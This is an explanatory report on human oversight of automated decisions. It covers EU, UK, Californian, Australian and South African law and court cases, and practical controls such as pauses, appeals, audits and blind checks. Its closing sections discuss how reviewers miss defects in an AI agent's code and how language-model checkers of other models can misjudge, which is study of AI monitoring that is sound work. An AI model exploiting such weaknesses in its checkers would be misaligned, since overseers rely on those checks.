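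Europe's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines in 2018 saying that an institution cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but lawyers take them seriously. A commentary in the National Law Review says routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

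The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed their cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications. A dismissal notice alone does not show how thorough the review was, and the drivers won because the court made Uber describe it.

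### SCHUFA and the divided decision

An institution can also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates people's credit scores and supplies them to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it had never seen the calculation.

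The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's step counted, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation of the score. The ruling closed this gap in accountability, which could arise without either company planning it.

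"Draws strongly" is still vague. It probably doesn't cover the admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' experiment, who used scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. It is also unclear how far the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own score and has a loan officer sign the result. The court was closing a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another acts on it, whereas a single bank holds all the information itself. But the court disregarded the second company's step because it hardly ever changes the outcome, and that reasoning applies equally to the loan officer.

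### What an institution has to explain

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), settled what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated check found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could use it, and neither would a detailed description of every step.

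The court suggested that an agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result. An explanation to the plumber might read, "Without the default recorded at your address, your risk would have been 5 per cent and we would have approved the loan." She would then see that the bank had counted a default that was not hers. She could not have learned this from the bank's general account of how it scores applicants.

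An agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest against the customer's. The agency therefore cannot decide alone what to withhold, though the customer may still not see everything. The ruling does not give anyone the power to change a score, so a customer who receives a correct explanation may still need Article 22 to contest the result.

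Courts and regulators have since applied these rules to other companies. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several examples. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

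### The fine on Uber

Uber has received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Reuters, which reviewed the decision, describes the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, for instance when a driver seemed to take detours to raise the fare, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention in these decisions. The regulator also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers about the automation.

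Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and a way to dispute a suspension. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The count of 126 drivers covers only one year out of five and one of the reasons for deactivation. It leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published a total. Dividing the fine by 126 therefore overstates the amount per driver, and the result of about €6.5 million makes the fine sound excessive. The law lets regulators set fines by a company's size, up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, so that large companies cannot treat them as a minor cost. This fine was about 1.85 per cent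 of Uber's turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land.

The dispute about permanent deactivations is over whether Uber's staff reviewed them, and it resembles the earlier Amsterdam case. If they did, a court will have to decide whether the review could have changed the decisions. The regulator found that there had been no review, so it did not have to decide how good a review must be.

### Six years from complaint to fine

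The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which filed a complaint with CNIL in 2020 and added to it in 2021. Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority had to investigate and then agree its decision with other European regulators. The same complaint led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

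The third fine came six years after the complaint and about four years after the conduct ended. The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped, but it is unclear whether the investigation was the reason. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision, and Uber had grown since 2022, so the delay may also have raised the maximum.

Uber has appealed, so the final amount may be lower. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, almost 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

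The drivers receive none of this money. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, which helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver whose account the software closed in 2018 needed a person to review his case that week, before he missed a rent payment. A fine eight years later mainly confirms that he was right. The fine may help drivers on other platforms more, if managers there now expect to be caught.

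### Oversight built into the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly concerns decisions that nobody reviews. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how well a person can oversee a system, even when that person makes the final decision. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits.

The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias. For certain remote face recognition systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

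Article 26 also requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, Articles 14 and 26 come close to requiring the first, second and fourth of the five conditions for accountable oversight. But most of Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. A bank could install a screen that shows the stray default on the plumber's file, train its officers to recognise one, and still give them only five minutes per file.

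These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies would follow were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that buys a scoring system in 2026 therefore has more than a year in which Article 14 does not bind it, though the GDPR does.

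People who work through platforms have stronger protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people for effective oversight, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding the software. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. These rules address workload and fear of blame, two of the main reasons reviewers leave errors uncorrected. A driver could have had an answer within two weeks if the rules had applied to Uber in 2018, but the directive cannot ensure that the person answering has looked carefully.

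### Moves towards a looser rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could make the same decision. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could make it would no longer count against the company. Platforms could then argue more easily that they need automatic suspensions to manage their contracts with thousands of drivers.

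The EU adopted the part of the package that postponed the AI Act's duties, but had not adopted the change to Article 22 when the Dutch authority fined Uber. In early November 2026, the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) still described the three existing exceptions as EU law.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a company make significant automated decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests if it doesn't use sensitive data. The company must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them a human review if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature is harder to rely on than under the EU's wording. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as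 meaningful. Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process might not have been lawful in Britain either.

Customers who complain get a human review under both systems, but an EU company that cannot use an exception must have a person look at every case, while a British one can wait for objections. Waiting costs less and may direct reviewers towards doubtful cases, but it relies on people knowing that they can object. PPC Land reports that a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

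### California and Australia

In 2026 California banned employers from dismissing workers based on an AI system's decision alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar ban in October 2025, objecting that it would require employers to give notice even for innocuous tools. A ban on AI-only dismissals has the same weakness as the word "solely", because it does not specify how much a manager must do before the decision counts as the manager's own.

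Regulations from California's privacy agency define human involvement more precisely than most laws do. From January 2027, they give people rights when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who only compares a score with a cutoff would fail this test. A company that fails it has not necessarily broken the law, but it must inform people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out of the automated decision.

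Australian courts have had to rule on whether a computer's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer used a program to produce a letter that apparently told a taxpayer a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. The tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive it, because no officer had gone through the mental process of doing so. The taxpayer therefore could not rely on the letter. Some Australian statutes avoid this result by treating a program's decision as one made by the department's most senior official. This gives claimants a decision to appeal, even though the official has never seen their case.

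After the Robodebt inquiry, the government promised a general legal framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. It consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025, but the framework is still only planned. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs. The disclosure need not include the reasons a program refused a particular person.

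A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, allows automated "evaluative determinations". Evaluative questions, such as how far an impairment limits what a person can do, require someone to weigh the facts of a case. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, then the government's adviser on administrative law, recommended that software generally make decisions only where no discretion is involved. The bill departs from that advice before the general framework exists. The minister's consistency argument for the aged care tool is weaker here because evaluative questions often depend on differences that forms don't record.

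### The South African grant case

A constitution can protect people where data law doesn't. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month to some eight million people. Regulations of April 2022 required applicants to apply online. Software then checked their bank accounts and several government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records. If the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

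The bank check showed that money had arrived but not why. Suppose a woman without work receives R700 from her brother to pay for their mother's medicine. This exceeds the income limit of R624 a month, so the program treats her as too well off. The legal scholar Gaffley mentions loans and money held for someone else as other deposits that the program could wrongly count as income. If the woman appealed, the rules barred her from submitting new evidence, so she could not show where the R700 came from, and the appeal repeated the mistake.

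Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the drop to the new digital process, but the regulations that introduced it also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, before a settlement raised it to R624. The lower limit would have reduced approvals even if the software had made no errors. A 2021 report by university researchers and Treasury officials provides a better estimate of the errors. It suggested that old employment data led to the rejection of about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, but it predates the 2022 rules and so does not measure their effect.

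Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud but held that they must be reasonable and must not reduce the number of eligible people for budgetary reasons. He declared the online-only rule unconstitutional and let people apply at the agency's offices. He also limited "income" to money received regularly from work, business or investments. The government had already conceded in court that its appeal process was too narrow, and he deleted the word "not" from a regulation to allow new evidence on appeal.

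Twala also struck down the bank and database checks. This goes further than letting people correct mistakes, and it supports the Treasury's worry that the state would have no reliable way to test applicants' means. The campaigners had proposed a narrower order for the bank check, requiring the agency to disregard the results until it showed the court that it had fixed the faults. That would have led to a better check, whereas Twala's order leaves the government to devise a new one.

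The government announced in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* (Department of Social Development, 2025) that it would appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the campaigners' counsel put appeals against refused grants at a million a month, of which the state rejects 99 per cent. Many of these applicants may not qualify, but an appeal decided on the same records will rarely reveal an error in them.

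The department's counsel replied that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never replace it. He is probably right about the whole caseload, but appeals are a smaller task. At ten minutes each, a million appeals would take about 167,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 1,200 officials. That would be expensive but possible, and fewer people would need to appeal if the first check no longer counted every deposit as income.

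The appeal judges had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). In South Africa, an appeal ordinarily suspends a court's order, so applicants have gained little from a judgment that is almost two years old. The government has put off its plan for a permanent basic income until the court decides.

### Which of the five conditions the law secures

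The table compares these rules with the five conditions for accountable oversight: information, competence, time, authority and a forum. "Yes" means the rule requires the condition, whether or not institutions comply.

| | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 22, with its guidelines and rulings** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **AI Act, from December 2027** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
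| **Platform Work Directive** | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| **UK Act of 2025** | In part | In part | No | In part | Yes |
| **California's privacy regulations** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
| **South African order, if upheld** | On appeal | No | No | On appeal | Yes |

The entries for Article 22 rely heavily on the 2018 guidelines, since the article mentions only "human intervention". The entries for Britain depend on how regulators and ministers define meaningful involvement. Under the AI Act, authorities mainly examine the system, so a person contesting a single decision may have to use another law. In California, the privacy agency and the attorney general can act against a company, but the people affected generally cannot sue under these regulations.

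Courts and regulators usually judge the institution, and seldom the person who reviewed the case. The Dutch authority fined Uber without having to identify the manager who set the minimum rating drivers needed to keep their accounts. This avoids blaming a junior employee for a system they had little control over, but it also means that the manager may never have to explain the choice of rating.

Lawmakers neglect time for review more than any other condition. The benefits office in the earlier example could meet most of these requirements by training every reviewer, showing them the whole file and letting them change any result, even if it gave them about 50 seconds per case. Only the Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to employ enough people, would give an inspector a clear reason to object, and it doesn't apply to benefits offices.

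## How oversight can be built in, tested and restored

An institution that complies with these laws still has to decide when people can stop a system, who hears appeals and how to check whether its reviewers catch errors. The table lists the main controls in the order they apply.

| Control | What triggers it | Who acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before use** | A plan to adopt or substantially change a system | The agency's leaders, then the public or an elected body | Months of delay |
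| **Limits and pauses** | A number crosses a threshold | Software, under a rule people set in advance | Good decisions stop along with bad ones |
| **Shut-off** | Signs that the system is misbehaving | A named person on duty | Staff to keep watch, and a backlog afterwards |
| **Appeal** | A complaint from someone affected | An official who did not make the decision | Staff time and refunds |
| **Expiry date** | The calendar | The body that approved the system | A new evaluation |
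| **Manual fallback** | A shut-off or a scheduled drill | Officials who can decide cases by hand | Wages for skills the office seldom needs |

### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green wants governments to rely less on individual reviewers and more on what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and have it approved by the public or an elected body. Green would presume that human review does not work until the agency produced evidence that it did.

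He would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, however accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency would have to establish how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. That trust would depend on tests for the specific task and on whether outsiders can inspect the code and data. Trustworthy software could take over a decision that needs little discretion, such as matching a number plate to a fine. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency could add software only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

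Australia's aged care assessment arguably needs much discretion. Under Green's scheme, the health department would have had to compare assessors who used the tool with assessors who didn't. He suggests running such experiments first with lay people, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who will use the system. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and software together before launch.

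For the approval stage, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want new surveillance technology must report on its uses and effects to the council, which discusses the report in an open meeting and can then refuse permission. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how it responded. Courts can check that the agency did so, but commenters cannot veto the rule.

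An agency that makes the case for its own software can choose tests that make it look good, and councillors will usually know less about the software than its sponsors do. Robodebt officials misled the cabinet, and they could have misled a council too. Approval also goes out of date, as the Ombudsman found when the health department defended its aged care tool with trials of earlier versions. Green has good evidence that reviewers alone are a weak safeguard, but he does not test whether public approval leads to better decisions.

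### Limits, pauses and shut-off duties

Financial markets have more experience with automatic controls than public offices do. The simplest control is a limit that a firm's software checks before it sends an order. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the US market access rule, in effect since 2011, requires brokers to maintain controls on the risks of trading directly on an exchange. The rule therefore already applied to Knight Capital when its faulty server began trading in 2012. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and did not adequately review whether its controls worked. The SEC brought this case, its first under the rule, only after Knight had nearly collapsed.

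Exchanges can also pause a whole market, a control known as a circuit breaker. The 2010 flash crash did not reach the threshold for a pause, and US regulators later lowered it. Exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. At 20 per cent they close until the next morning. Separate price bands protect individual shares. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

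The market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. But a badly set threshold can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a pause at a fall of 5 per cent and a full closure at 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when it closed after less than half an hour of trading and the regulator suspended the scheme. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a pause could prevent them from selling.

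The EU also requires trading firms to have a shut-off. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, calls this "kill functionality" essential in case an algorithm behaves unexpectedly.

The regulation also specifies who has to act. In the UK version, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control team that does not report to that trader. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. After a failure, an investigator can therefore ask particular people why they authorised the algorithm or did not stop it.

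Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and, according to WilmerHale, ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions. Similarly, a benefits office that switches off a faulty program still has to find the people it has refused.

Public offices could copy the automatic pause that exchanges use. A rule that stopped new refusals whenever approvals fell by more than 20 per cent in a month would have taken effect in April 2022, when South Africa's grant approvals dropped suddenly, and given officials time to find out how much of the drop came from errors. The office would also have to decide how to treat claimants during the pause. Traders keep what they own when an exchange pauses, but a new claimant may have nothing to live on until decisions resume. Continuing existing payments and making provisional ones to new claimants would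 protect people, but the office might never recover some of the money.

Not everyone who can reject a single result needs the power to stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes and scores job applicants, and makes more transcription mistakes with some than with others. A recruiter can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. The people who monitor the whole system, or its compliance with the law, can switch the scoring off. The recruiter needs a quick way to reach them, because she may be the first to notice the problem.

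### Appeals that correct more than one file

An appeal should go to someone new to the case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking that a different person actually re-examines it. De Troya and colleagues report that the Dutch city that uses Avola passes a complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, who knows the file but may not want to admit a mistake. The new reviewer also needs the authority to accept fresh evidence and depart from the software's rule, or the appeal will only repeat the calculation.

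To help correct similar cases, whoever upholds an appeal should also record whether the error came from a wrong fact, a faulty data source or the rule itself. Suppose a widow wins her heating grant because the council's register still listed a son who had moved out. The program has stored the reason for every refusal, so the council can list all 400 households it refused because of a second registered adult and ask each who lives there. If a quarter can show that they live alone, the council owes 100 more grants, or £30,000. If clerks had decided the cases by hand, the council would have to reread its files to find these households.

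The £30,000 also gives the council a reason not to look. To counter this, a rule could require a named official to correct the similar cases, or record why not, once three appeals have succeeded for the same reason. The Robodebt refunds to about 381,000 people show that an agency can correct cases in bulk, though the government agreed to them only after losing in court.

A low number of appeals does not prove that the appeals process works, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests also measuring how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it changes a decision and how often the same problem recurs. Recurrence is the most useful of these measures for automated decisions, because a faulty rule will keep producing the same successful appeals until someone fixes it.

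### Expiry dates and a working fallback

An expiry date ends an agency's permission to use a system after, say, three years, unless the body that granted it renews the permission based on new evidence. Without such a date, the system continues if nobody acts. The European Commission's trading regulation has a weaker version, in which firms assess themselves each year and their permission does not lapse.

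Expiry dates have had mixed results in other areas. The US government had used one surveillance power to collect telephone records in bulk, and Congress let it lapse in March 2020. Congress renewed another, which covers foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A legislature is especially likely to renew a bad benefits system if letting it expire would stop all payments, so an expiry date is of little use without a fallback.

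A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software teams, recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular tests of how many planted faults people find unaided. If 20 officials at a benefits office each spent one day a month deciding cases by hand, the office would lose the equivalent of roughly one full-time post. It could also use the exercise to compare their decisions with the program's.

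The same 20 officials could not replace the program, because they have time for fewer than a tenth of the day's cases. The office therefore has to decide in advance which cases to handle first, such as new claimants with no income, and which payments simply continue. When the WannaCry attack locked computers in English hospitals in May 2017, many staff went back to pen and paper. They kept treating urgent patients, but the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A drill would show an office how many cases it would leave undone without its program.

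### What registers and audits can show

People outside an agency cannot demand any of these controls for a system they don't know exists. Australian agencies must publish information about how they make decisions that affect the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees access to government information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four of them disclosed their use of automation in the information they must publish. Nine more referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published guidelines or policies on automation.

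The 17 per cent figure may understate disclosure, because an agency with permission to automate decisions may not do so, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did. It found outside evidence that some of the agencies that did not disclose automation probably used it. The report's text gives the number of these as two, but its agency-by-agency results show three. The disclosure rate among agencies that automate decisions is 17 per cent if all 23 do so, but 57 per cent if only those three and the four that disclosed it do.

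One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI for decisions without human oversight. The OAIC learned from a document accompanying a legal instrument that the regulator calculated its fees automatically. Both statements could be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but the website would have given readers the wrong impression.

The health department was among the four agencies that disclosed their use. Its web page gave a basic description and some brief examples, but at the time of the review the full formula behind its aged care tool was not public. The Robodebt inquiry had recommended more than this, including a plain-language explanation of each automated process and access for independent experts to business rules and algorithms. The Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* notes that the OAIC's draft guidance now refers to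 the review's recommendations on publishing policies and procedures.

Australian law also discourages secrecy by barring an agency from disadvantaging someone under an unpublished rule if knowing about the rule would have let that person lawfully avoid the disadvantage. A pensioner who lost a grant because she left an income field blank, when she could have typed a zero, might have a good argument, but she would first have to find out that the rule existed.

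Even a full register entry has limits. The Dutch city's register recorded the assessments of Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights only as "Yes", without stating who had carried them out or what they had found. Civil society staff in de Troya and colleagues' study could not tell whether the assessments applied to the current version of the software. An employee of the municipal ombudsman said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The register also left out the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions.

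Registers can still help inside an institution. De Troya and colleagues cite research which found that filling one in had a "disciplinary effect", because staff had to list their systems and check that someone had considered the risks. For outsiders, a register is most useful for working out what to ask for next.

An audit goes further because the auditor can examine the system, but what the audit finds depends heavily on who chooses the test. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. All eight were 68 to 70 per cent accurate when measured against human coding, yet 24 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. A rule that referred low-scoring answers to a person flagged about 11 questions (0.9 per cent) in one set-up and about 490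 (41 per cent) in another.

Yorke could also raise one set-up's reported accuracy from 69.6 to 79 per cent just by leaving out questions on which the set-ups disagreed. The model is older and made no decisions about individuals, but an agency could inflate its own system's accuracy in the same way. An auditor should therefore ask which cases the agency excluded and test the exact version in use. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents. The British ones mostly call for public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU leaves much of the testing to suppliers and lets them choose important measures and thresholds. In both cases, the organisation being examined has a lot of influence over what counts as passing.

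Auditors also need to draw their own sample of cases, so that they depend less on officials' honesty than the Ombudsman did when he first investigated Robodebt.

### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers change the software's result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing it with the software's measured error rate, since a reviewer who never overrides a program with known errors is not reviewing. But a high override rate can come from reviewers who change good decisions. The share of appeals that succeed is just as ambiguous, because a low share may mean the decisions were right or that appeal officers uphold every decision.

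Planted errors are a clearer test because the tester knows which cases are wrong. Airport screening software already uses them, occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and then telling the screener it was a test. A benefits office could add invented claims with known mistakes to its reviewers' work, as long as it removed them before sending any letters about them.

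In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which the researchers had warned participants covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure of their decisions would therefore reveal very little about whether they catch defects.

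Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions fared. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. The study was a laboratory experiment in programming, so its percentages don't carry over to a benefits office. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training with cases known to be wrong, and says that where managers count completed cases, overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career.

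Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many real errors get through, an institution can have qualified people decide a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the software's result or the reviewer's decision.

Suppose reviewers look at 5,000 decisions and change 40, all correctly. Their manager can truthfully report that every override was right. A blind check of 200 of the final decisions then finds 12 wrong, or 6 per cent. If the sample is typical, about 300 of the 5,000 final decisions are wrong. The software originally made about 340 errors, and the reviewers caught

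40 / (40 + 300) = 11.8 per cent

of them. A sample of 200 leaves some uncertainty. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10 per cent, which means between about 170 and 510 remaining errors, so the reviewers caught somewhere between 7 and 19 per cent. Even the best of these figures means that they missed four errors in five.

At ten minutes a case, checking 200 cases takes about 33 hours, or one person's working week. Checking 800 cases would take a month and, if 6 per cent were again wrong, would narrow the range to between 9 and 15 per cent. If a sample of 200 contained no errors, as many as 75 or so could still remain among the 5,000.

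The result also depends on how accurate the checkers are. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of correct decisions, the true number of remaining errors is nearer 200, and the reviewers caught about 16 per cent of all errors. A second checker should therefore look at every case in which the first disagrees with the original decision.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a similar measure, the expected number of unaudited errors divided by the expected number of all errors, and looks for ways to keep it below a chosen limit with as few audits as possible. But in the example, the reviewers had looked at all 5,000 cases, so by this measure no error would have escaped. An institution that uses the formula also has to count the errors that its reviewers saw and let through.

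The last test is how long it takes to stop a faulty system. Australia's employment department took months to pause unlawful payment cancellations it already knew about. Better monitoring would not have shortened that delay, which depended on whether somebody had the authority to pause the system and was willing to use it. An institution can run a drill in which it reports an invented fault to the person on duty and times how long it takes to halt a test copy of the system. The drill will also show whether anyone knows whose permission that person needs.

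### Delay, paperwork and automated checkers

Controls take time, and the delay can hurt the people the controls are meant to protect. Suppose a new program would cut a benefits office's wrong decisions from 300 a day to 200. If public approval takes six months, or about 125 working days, the office makes 12,500 more wrong decisions than it would have with the new program. That is a good reason to match the procedure to the stakes, and to run the new program alongside the old one during the wait to collect evidence. It is a weaker reason to skip approval, because the office cannot know that the new program is better until somebody has tested it.

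A control can also become a formality, as when an agency copies last year's justification or an official ticks a box to say that she considered similar cases. More forms are unlikely to help. It is more useful to find out when the control last stopped or changed something, and to compare that with the results of blind checks. An approval body that has never refused a system may have seen only good ones, but if blind checks keep finding errors in systems it approved, it probably isn't examining them closely.

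Institutions may also automate the controls. This works well for a trading pause, where people have agreed on the number that should trigger it and no person could react in time. It is harder to justify when one language model judges whether another has treated a claimant correctly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as checkers on 19 compliance tasks. When the checkers could see the contrary evidence, they found nearly all the errors. But when they also received a detailed record of the steps the first model claimed to have taken, some rejected more of the correct answers.

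The amount of information a checker is given can therefore affect how many good applications an office sends back, and the checker cannot be held accountable for that choice. The office has to name a person who can compare the checker's verdicts with blind human decisions, change its settings and switch it off. This work is still necessary when the two models agree. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same answer to 191 questions, and that answer differed from the human coders' every time. The same person should be responsible for both the first program and its checker, because separate managers could blame each other for a wrong refusal that both programs passed.
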